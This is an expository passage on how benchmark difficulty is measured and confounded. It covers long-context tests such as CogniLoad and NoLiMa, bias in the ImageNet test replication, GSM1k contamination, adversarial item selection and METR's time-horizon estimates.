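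Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) made an early attempt to separate input length from question difficulty in *Same Task, More Tokens*. They wrote 300 true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts, such as who is younger than whom, and expanded each fact into a paragraph. They then padded the inputs from about 250 tokens to about 3,000. The average accuracy of five models fell from 92% to 68%.

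Padding with extracts from books mostly lowered accuracy more than padding with paragraphs from similar questions, although Levy and colleagues had expected the similar paragraphs to be harder to ignore. Accuracy also declined when the padding was only copies of the two key paragraphs, so irrelevant text was not the only cause. Most models did better when the key paragraphs were next to each other, and often best when those paragraphs came last.

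### CogniLoad's puzzles

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) varied length along with two other properties. Each puzzle describes several people, then lists updates that the solver must apply in order. In one example, Brent starts with green socks and purple gloves and last listened to classical music. The first update is that everyone in green socks listens to electronic music. The second is that people who last listened to classical music and wear purple gloves put on yellow ones. The second update would have applied to Brent at the start, but no longer does. The final question is about one attribute of one person, such as the colour of Brent's socks.

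The generator has three parameters:

- Intrinsic difficulty, d, is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10. It sets the number of attributes and people (with a minimum of two people) and the maximum number of conditions and changes in an update.
- Length, N, is the number of updates: 20, 50, 100 or 250.
- The needle-to-hay ratio, ρ, is the share of updates that change the person in the question. It has seven values from 5% to 95%. The other updates are distractors in the same format, so a higher ρ means a lower distractor density.

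These values give 140 combinations. Kaiser and colleagues tested 13 open models on 100 puzzles per combination (14,000 per model). They tested nine other models, including GPT-5 and o3, on 10 puzzles per combination (1,400 per model). Every length N has the same mix of d and ρ, as in Hooker's factorial design, so neither can confound the effect of N.

A longer puzzle has more text and also takes more steps to solve, even if most of its updates are distractors. At a ρ of 50%, going from 20 to 250 updates raises the number of relevant ones from 10 to 125. Distractors never change the person in the question, so a solver can ignore everyone else, but it must still check every update against that person's current state.

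Accuracy fell steeply with length. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 89% of puzzles with 20 updates and 27% of those with 250. Only GPT-5 (76%) and o3 (68%) stayed above 50% at 250 updates.

### What the coefficients mean

Kaiser and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each model's results:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_N \log_{10} N + \beta_d\,d + \beta_{\rho^2}\,\rho^2 + \beta_\rho\,\rho$$

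Here P is the chance of a correct answer, and P/(1 − P) is the odds. The coefficient β_d is the change in the log-odds when d rises by one, and β_N is the change when the number of updates rises tenfold. For GPT-5, one more unit of d multiplies the odds by 0.68, and doubling the number of updates multiplies them by 0.21. If accuracy started at 90%, the first change alone would lower it to about 86%, and the second alone would lower it to about 66%. The two coefficients for ρ have to be read together, because a negative β_ρ with a positive β_ρ² describes a curve that falls and then rises.

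The last two columns of the table show the values of N and d at which the regression predicts 50% accuracy, with the other parameters at their averages.

| Model | β_d | β_N | β_ρ | β_ρ² | N at 50% accuracy | d at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.39 | −5.11 | −7.04 | 5.62 | 383 | 14.8 |
| o3 | −0.22 | −4.26 | −2.72 | 2.07 | 357 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.22 | −3.96 | −4.87 | 5.10 | 164 | 11.7 |
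| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.41 | −9.15 | −1.67 | 1.76 | 153 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | −0.30 | −3.28 | −3.50 | 3.92 | 70 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.17 | −0.46 | −1.53 | 1.24 | 0 | −4.1 |

GPT-5 ranks first for length and o3 ranks first for intrinsic difficulty. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also swap places between the two rankings. But the top two values in each column are extrapolations, because no puzzle had more than 250 updates or a d above 10.

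A coefficient near zero does not mean a model is robust. Qwen3-1.7B has the β_d closest to zero in the table, but its accuracy was close to chance. The attribute in the question has three possible values when d is 1 and eleven when d is 10, so random guessing would be correct 33% and 9% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B scored 33% and 11%. Random guessing would give a β_d of about −0.18, so the model's −0.17 could be due entirely to the change in the number of possible answers.

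Kaiser and colleagues limited the prompt and response together to 32,000 tokens, which affects the ranking by length. At 250 updates, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the limit on 268 of 350 puzzles and GPT-5 on 32. Over all lengths, the limit caused 317 of Gemini's 349 failures. The other 32 were wrong answers, while GPT-5 gave more than 70 wrong answers. Gemini's steep β_N therefore largely measures how much it writes. Gemini might have beaten GPT-5 with a higher limit, although the puzzles it didn't finish were probably harder than the rest.

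### Why fewer distractors can make a puzzle harder

Most models did worst when 25% to 50% of the updates were relevant, and better when the share was lower or higher. The squared term for distractor density is statistically significant for 18 of the 22 models. Three of the exceptions, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempted only 1,400 puzzles each, which made a curve harder to detect.

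In slides about the study, Kaiser and colleagues attribute the U-shape to two competing effects of raising ρ. The definition of ρ suggests that the solver has less to ignore but must change the person's attributes more often. In a puzzle with 100 updates, raising ρ from 5% to 95% reduces the number of distractors from 95 to 5 and increases the number of relevant updates from 5 to 95.

Models respond differently to this trade-off. As ρ rose, EXAONE-Deep-32B's accuracy fell from 47% to 32%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 38% to 53%. EXAONE led by 9 points on puzzles with many distractors and trailed by 21 on those with few, so their ranking depends on ρ, which most long-context benchmarks don't report.

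The U-shape mostly disappears at 250 updates, where Kaiser and colleagues conclude that length becomes the main cause of failure. But most models scored only 20% to 30% on these puzzles, and random guessing would average 19% across the five values of d. Scores so close to chance leave little room for ρ to affect them.

The slides also report that in 17 of the 22 models, difficulty and length together lowered accuracy by more than their separate effects predict. GPT-5 and o3 showed no such interaction, but a modest one could have gone undetected with 1,400 puzzles per model.

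### Changing the filler at a fixed length

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) kept the length and the position of the answer fixed and changed only the surrounding text. The input contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to give the code at the end. With neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of similar statements about codes, it was right 11% to 21% of the time.

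Liu drew the nouns in these statements at random from a list of 51, so some statements gave the river a different code. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models Liu tested were right 97% to 100% of the time when no statement contradicted the correct code, and 25% to 52% of the time when at least one did. The statements don't indicate which code is correct, so a contradiction makes the question ambiguous. A 32,000-token input contains about 50 other codes for the river on average, so picking one of the river's codes at random would succeed only about 2% of the time. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models failed to find the answer.

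Liu's explanation is based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a model gives to each earlier token. If the answer has score s* and the other tokens have scores s_j, the answer's weight is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

One other token with the same score halves this weight. A thousand tokens that each score 10 points lower reduce it only from 100% to about 96%, while 32,000 reduce it to about 41%. Liu measured the weight in over 126,000 trials and found that it explained 35% to 58% of the variation in each model's errors, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not manipulate the weight directly, so this is a correlation.

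*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues the opposite. Liu reports that it hid the filler from the model's attention but left the other tokens in their original positions, and performance still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. Liu reproduced a drop of 11 to 18 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. On the code task, however, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did not lower it. Liu argues that hidden filler creates gaps between positions that models never encounter in training.

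This objection is convincing for simple retrieval but less so for other tasks. Liu tested visible filler on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens. At that length, neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, but blank space lowered it to 36.0%.

Similar text can also lower accuracy without making the question ambiguous. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, found that, at a fixed length, distractors in the same format as the answer lowered accuracy most. Their theory replaces length with an "effective distractor count", the number of distractors whose attention scores could come close to the answer's.

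In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) tested much stronger models on lists of random letter strings totalling about 128,000 tokens. The models had to find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 with high reasoning effort succeeded 97% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 1% when eight decoys, each with one pair of strings out of order, were scattered through the list, but was 98% when the same kind of decoys were next to the target. The decoys make up about 0.2% of the list, so their placement mattered far more than their number.

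Token count also doesn't measure how much searching a task requires. Jain and Velingker shortened the strings in the list so that 60,000 fit in the same number of tokens as 26,000 longer ones, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. The main cause of failure across the benchmark was running out of output tokens. However, the limit was 128,000 in this test, compared with 16,000 in most others, so the shorter strings probably made the task harder rather than just exposing a tight limit.

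Decoys had a much smaller effect in lists made from real documents. In these lists, scattered decoys lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4's unchanged at 36%. These lists also had longer target sequences, so the source of the words may not be the only reason for the smaller effect.

Longer inputs can also change how much a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) added other text to mathematics problems and found scores 9% to 15% lower for four models on one benchmark. The models generated up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same problems.

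### Position and shared wording

The position of the evidence can affect accuracy even when the length of the text is fixed. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested a small classification model on inputs with 800 tokens of boilerplate. The model was right 62% of the time when the evidence came first, 42% when it was in the middle and 51% when it came last. If a benchmark put the evidence first in its short texts and in the middle of its long ones, part of the 20-point difference between those positions would look like an effect of length.

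When the question and the text share wording, a model can find the answer by searching for a word from the question. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed this shortcut. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question is who has been to Dresden. Answering correctly depends on knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. Modarressi and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and that 11 other models scored less than half of their short-text baselines.

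GPT-4o could answer almost every question when the text was short, so missing knowledge was not the problem. The extra step seems to matter more when there is more text to search, which is an example of effect modification.

### What an effective context length can tell a user

An effective context length is the longest input at which a model's score stays above a chosen threshold. The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts* puts the highest effective length on NoLiMa at 8,000 tokens, for GPT-4o. Such figures are useful for comparing models on one kind of text and for showing that a model can fail on inputs well below its maximum length.

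The figure can be very different on another test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for the same models on both NoLiMa and QA-1, a question-answering task.

| Model and test | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% | 71.4% |
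| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 69.8% |

If the threshold is 85% of the score at 4,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B has an effective length of 8,000 tokens on NoLiMa and 32,000 on QA-1. Qwen3-4B also reaches 32,000 on QA-1, but only 4,000 on NoLiMa. Lowering the threshold to 80% raises both models' effective length on QA-1 to 64,000 tokens but doesn't change it on NoLiMa.

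CogniLoad shows similar variation within one test. Its regression gives DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B an effective length of 70 updates at average difficulty. The same coefficients imply about 170 updates when the difficulty, d, is 1 and about 25 when it is 10.

A user therefore can't treat a published effective length as a safe limit for other documents. A folder with several versions of one contract contains competing answers that a novel does not. Search results are also harder filler because a search engine selects them for their similarity to the question. *UNREAL* (2026) found that retrieved distractors lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random ones, and that the gap grew with the amount of added text.

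Results broken down by several parameters would be more useful than results at a single length. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) crosses four lengths with ten positions, four levels of distractor similarity and four types of reasoning. A user could look up the combinations closest to their own documents. But with 3,200 items spread over 640 combinations, each combination has only five, so the user would have to average over several combinations to get a reliable estimate.

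## Test sets rebuilt or selected by difficulty

Size, clause density and length are indirect measures of difficulty. A benchmark builder can instead measure difficulty directly, by recording how people or models respond to each item, and use those responses to choose items. But these measurements contain error, and choosing items this way can bias a benchmark even when the errors average out to zero. The best-documented case is an attempt to rebuild a famous image-recognition test.

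### The rebuilt ImageNet test

ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes that an image classifier has to predict. By 2019, researchers had tuned their classifiers against the same test images for almost a decade, so their scores might have depended on those particular images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked this by building a new test set of 10,000 images with the same procedure as the original.

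They collected candidate images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, as ImageNet's builders had, and showed them to paid workers in grids of 48. The workers selected every image that showed an object of a given class, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each image, and the image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it. Images with low frequencies are often confusing or mislabelled, and classifiers do worse on them.

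To keep the two tests comparable, Recht and colleagues mixed some of the original images into the grids and estimated the distribution of selection frequencies in each class. They then drew ten new images per class to match that distribution. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range.

Accuracy nevertheless fell by about 11 to 14 points. The best classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential early neural network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, chance could explain about one point of the drop at most. The ranking of the classifiers barely changed.

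Each extra point of accuracy on the original test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This suggests that tuning to the old images did not cause the drop. If it had, later classifiers should have lost the most, since they came after more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that this argument would miss an effect that lowered every classifier's score equally. They thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder, and they built two more test sets from the same candidate images to see how much the selection mattered.

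| How the images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest frequencies per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of images alone changed accuracy by 14 points. But the original images had an average frequency of 0.71 in the same measurements, so the matched set should have been about as easy or slightly easier.

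### Bias from matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it.

Suppose every image has a true frequency of either 0.9 or 0.6. Pool A represents the original test, whose builders had already removed most of the poor images, and 80% of its images have a frequency of 0.9. Pool B represents the unfiltered Flickr candidates, and only 40% of its images have a frequency of 0.9. Ten workers judge each image, and a researcher matches images across the two pools if exactly eight workers selected each one.

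The probability that exactly eight of ten workers select an image with true frequency s is 45s⁸(1 − s)². This is 0.194 when s is 0.9 and 0.121 when s is 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the share of 0.9 images among those with eight votes is

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.8 \times 0.194}{0.8 \times 0.194 + 0.2 \times 0.121} \approx 0.865 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.4 \times 0.194}{0.4 \times 0.194 + 0.6 \times 0.121} \approx 0.52$$

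The average true frequency is therefore about 0.86 for the images from A and 0.75 for those from B, even though every image has the same measured frequency of 0.8. A classifier that is right on 85% of the images with a true frequency of 0.9 and 55% of those with a true frequency of 0.6 will score about 10 points lower on the images from B than on those from A.

This can happen without any biased workers, because pool B contains more 0.6 images that can reach eight votes by luck. The researcher can't see the difference in the votes used for matching, because every image in both groups has exactly eight. Ten new workers would reveal it, since on average about 8.6 of them would select an image from A and 7.5 an image from B.

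Using more workers per image reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Among images that exactly 32 of 40 workers selected, the average true frequencies are about 0.89 in A and 0.84 in B. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues derive a similar result for a whole test set. With n workers per image, a fraction c/(n + c) of the rebuilt set has the frequency distribution of the unfiltered candidates, where c depends on how the true frequencies are spread. If c is 4, that fraction is 29% with 10 workers and 9% with 40.

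### New measurements of the same images

Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the rebuilt set, so the rebuilt set went from slightly ahead to 4.5 points behind. Both averages were higher than in 2019, probably because the new workers all needed good approval records. The workers didn't know which set an image came from, so the stricter selection of workers is unlikely to have caused the 4.5-point gap.

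The 2019 data contained the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected with noisier matching. They also matched images using some of the workers' votes and found that those votes overstated the average frequency by 2 to 3 points compared with the remaining votes.

The remaining task was to estimate how accurate the classifiers would have been if the rebuilt set had had the same true frequencies as the original. This is standardisation, with selection frequency in the role that age had in Neison's comparison of districts. Reweighting the images by the new 40-worker measurements reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those measurements are noisy too, so Engstrom and colleagues applied two further corrections:

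- The jackknife recalculates an estimate with one worker left out at a time and uses the changes to estimate the bias. It reduced the drop to 4.6 points.
- A statistical model estimated the distribution of true frequencies directly, allowing for the random error in the votes. It reduced the drop to 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5.

Differences in selection frequency account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 70%, by the last estimate. The share depends on the model, but reweighting alone removes about half of the drop.

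The remaining 3.6 points may not reflect a weakness in the classifiers either. Some workers select more images than others regardless of what the images show, which adds noise that the model doesn't include. The original images also passed two rounds of judgement several years apart, possibly under slightly different standards, while the new ones passed only one.

The correction also weakened one of the 2019 arguments. After the correction, each extra point of accuracy on the original test corresponded to 1.01 (±0.09) extra points on the new one. Later classifiers therefore no longer had a clear advantage on the new images, though they had no clear disadvantage either.

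All these figures describe classifiers from before 2019, but the bias can affect any test set that someone matches in this way. It distorted the level of accuracy far more than the ranking. A simple model from Recht and colleagues shows how that can happen. Each classifier has one skill level s, the images' difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and accuracy is

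$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Harder images raise μ and lower every score, but a more skilled classifier always stays ahead. The ranking would be less secure if classifiers had different strengths, like the two models whose order depended on the share of familiar items.

### GSM1k and memorised arithmetic problems

Copies of popular benchmarks often end up in training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that GPT-3's developers flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated, and that new benchmarks quickly spread to other websites and datasets. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K, the set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They kept GSM1k private (*A Careful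 Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

The writers saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote new ones with the same number. Zhang and colleagues then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched, which left 1,205. They checked the result in several ways:

- Annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and tried to find the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.
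- In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on it at almost every model size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models had little or no gap.

The checks can't exclude a small difference in difficulty. The number of problems solved varied between annotators with a standard deviation of about one, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly half a problem fewer on GSM1k to one more. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B are too weak to solve many problems in either set, so any gap in their scores would be small. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of steps is only a rough measure of difficulty, and they describe the two sets as highly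 similar but not identically distributed.

The bias in the ImageNet study is less of a concern here, because it comes from selecting items by a noisy measurement and the size of an answer is known exactly. The number of steps is noisier, but the problem writers aimed for a given number instead of picking problems from a much harder pool. The greater risk is that the problems differ in some property that nobody matched, such as how naturally they are worded.

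Such a difference should affect models of similar ability in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues found that some models fell well below their GSM8K scores while others with similar GSM8K scores did not. Imperfect matching is therefore unlikely to explain the largest gaps, though either it or chance could account for a point or two. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) lists 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. With sets of these sizes, the gap for a model that solves about 70% of each set has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points.

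Zhang and colleagues tested memorisation more directly by measuring the probability that each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). However, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral-8x22B assigned the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models but had similar gaps. The Llemma models assigned high probabilities and had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

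Memorisation therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. Developers might also train on problems that resemble GSM8K, or choose the version of a model that scores best on it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) compares this to reusing a validation set, because researchers gradually settle on methods that suit a popular benchmark even if no model sees its answers. All these causes make GSM8K scores too high, but removing the test problems from the training data would prevent only memorisation.

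A model may have seen the test and still show no gap, because a model strong enough to solve a problem gains little from remembering it. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of a gap. Zhang and colleagues doubt that its developers cleaned the training data for that model alone, and think it more likely that the model could also solve new problems. If so, familiarity with the test would help weaker models more. Even models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2, with a gap of 6 points, solved more than half of GSM1k.

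### Keeping the items that earlier models failed

Recht and Zhang tried to preserve the difficulty of a test. Other benchmark builders raise it by keeping the items that existing models get wrong. This practice, called adversarial selection, keeps a benchmark useful when scores approach 100%, but the new score doesn't measure performance on the original mix of items.

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, measured the effect on three image collections, including CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They defined an image's difficulty as the average error of earlier models on it. Half of each adversarial set was a random sample of the original images, and the other half was the hardest of the remaining images. They then trained classifiers on the original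 or adversarial sets and tested them on new samples.

| Images and classifier | Trained and tested on original set | Trained and tested on adversarial set | Trained on adversarial set, tested on original | Estimate of previous column from adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 77.1% | 69.1% | 76.7% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, simple network | 43.2% | 26.6% | 33.8% | 33.6% |
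| Fashion-MNIST, simple network | 78.3% | 57.3% | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple network, hard images balanced by class | 78.3% | 65.4% | 75.0% | 78.8% |

For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 69.1% when both the training and test sets became adversarial. But the adversarially trained network still scored 76.7% on the original test images, so almost all of the drop came from having more hard images in the test set. The simple network's accuracy fell by 16.6 points when both sets were adversarial and by 9.4 points when only the training set was, so adversarial training had made it much worse on the original mix of images.

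The estimates in the last column of the table also come from standardisation. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues calculated accuracy at each of five difficulty levels on the adversarial test, then weighted the levels by their shares of the original set. The estimates are within one point of the measured scores in the first three rows. The method requires images at a given level to be of the same kind in both sets. This condition fails in the last row, where balancing the classes changed which images were at each level, and the estimate was almost 4 points too high. The condition could also fail for new items written specifically to fool a model, because these could differ from ordinary items of equal difficulty.

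Selecting items by past failure has the same problem with noise as the rebuilt ImageNet test. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 items and a 30% chance of solving each of another 500, so it scores about 60%. A benchmark builder runs it once and keeps the roughly 400 items it fails, about 50 from the first group and 350 from the second. The model's score on these items is zero by construction. On a second try, it would solve about 45 + 105 = 150 of them, or 37.5%. A new model of the same ability would also score about 37.5%, which could look like a large improvement over the old model's zero.

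Items that are hard for one model may be easy for another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice questions whose builders wanted to prevent models from guessing the answer from the options alone. They filtered the items until Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% right with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% of the same items right without seeing the questions. The filter removed the clues that Haiku could use but left many others.

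Difficulty for one group of models can still predict difficulty for others. In *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), three small models sorted pairs of responses into easy, medium and hard, and other models also scored lower on the hard pairs. As with the puzzles calibrated to Gemini 3 Flash, the order of difficulty seems to transfer to other models better than the exact scores do, so adversarial selection is better at making a test harder than at setting its difficulty for the next model.

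Some test sets meant to be hard for models are easier for them than for people. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) compared models with 172 people on four question sets, and the models did better on one of them, Bamboogle.

A filter can also favour the models it uses. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety test in Japanese, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused. Claude and GPT models later averaged 8.81 and 8.75 for safety, compared with 6.17 for three models from outside the five families. The other three families did not score substantially above the outside models, so *JMedEthicBench* attributes the high scores to Claude's and GPT's strong safety training. But if Claude and GPT refused the most questions during filtering, the filter would have favoured them most, which could also explain their scores.

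Combining results from many models makes a difficulty estimate less dependent on any one of them. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) rated the difficulty of GSM8K problems using the results of thousands of models from a public leaderboard, and gave an uncertainty for each rating. Sun and colleagues argue that a difficulty estimate should account for how capable the models that failed an item were, as well as the item's failure rate. Adjusting for capability matters most when different models attempted different items. If every model attempts every item the same number of times, the basic version of item response theory ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates.

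A test that drops its easy items also can't detect when a model gets worse at them. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues removed the easiest images from one of their adversarial sets, which left the lowest fifth of the difficulty scale empty. Almost every classifier trained on that set became less accurate on the easiest images, but a test drawn from the same set contained none of them. Sun and colleagues prove that running a benchmark more times will not reveal an improvement confined to a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no items. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at each level of difficulty instead of a single average, which would at least show when a level is empty.

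## Human working time as a measure of task difficulty

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. These tasks have no obvious measure of size. One may need a two-line change to a very large program, and another a short program that takes days to get right. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

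Human working time can put a ten-second question and a week-long project on the same scale, but it measures difficulty for a model only indirectly. A task can take a person all day because it involves a lot of typing or because it needs one rare idea, and the first kind of task may be much easier for a model than the second.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The method has five steps:

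1. METR assembles tasks that a program can score. The original suite combined the HCAST and RE-Bench collections with 66 new, shorter tasks called SWAA.
2. People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks. METR uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length, or an estimate if nobody succeeded.
3. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
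4. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer.

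The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's time horizons for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon is about 10.7 times as long, a difference of 3.4 doublings. Over that range the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so b is about 0.41 and each doubling of task length cuts the odds by a third. The same curve predicts 71% success on one-hour tasks and 33% on 16-hour tasks. The model should therefore fail some tasks much shorter than its nearly five-hour horizon and complete some that are much longer.

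Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects that 50% is a low bar, and in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* he asks for results at 95% or 99% success. The formula can produce such figures, but they would mean little. For Claude Opus 4.5, it gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and on whatever goes wrong in a few very short tasks.

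The choice between 50% and 80% can also change how two models compare. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had recorded at the time, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. Its 50% horizon was nearly eleven times as long as its 80% horizon, compared with roughly five times for models in the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues.

### Current estimates and their uncertainty

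METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves, and the best models now solve many of the longest ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

In May 2026, METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, and METR considers higher values unreliable. Eight attempts at each of those five would give 40 results but still only five examples of long tasks, so the extra attempts would not show whether all five happened to suit a model.

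In reply to complaints about the wide intervals, METR staff have said that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Every model is tested on the same tasks, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant even when their intervals overlap. As with other paired comparisons, the difference applies only to that mix of tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand. The new suite also includes tasks with far longer human times than those in the original, but these times are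 estimates, which are less reliable than timed attempts.

For the update, METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person much less than a week, so task length is unlikely to explain that result.

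### Other properties that change with task length

METR didn't create long tasks by making short ones longer. Its shortest tasks come mainly from SWAA and its longer ones from HCAST and RE-Bench, so the source of the tasks changes along with their length. At least four other properties could change too:

- A precise specification tells the agent exactly what to produce, while a vague one leaves it to guess what the user wants.
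- If the agent can check its result automatically, it can find its own mistakes and try again.
- A messy setting may involve other people, limited resources or mistakes that are costly to undo.
- A task close to the training data may need only a method the model has already practised.

METR's tasks cover only part of the range of possible tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program can score every task, none involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. His conclusion is too strong if the horizon is at least a fair measure of one kind of software work, but the differences do limit how well the horizon applies to other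 kinds of work.

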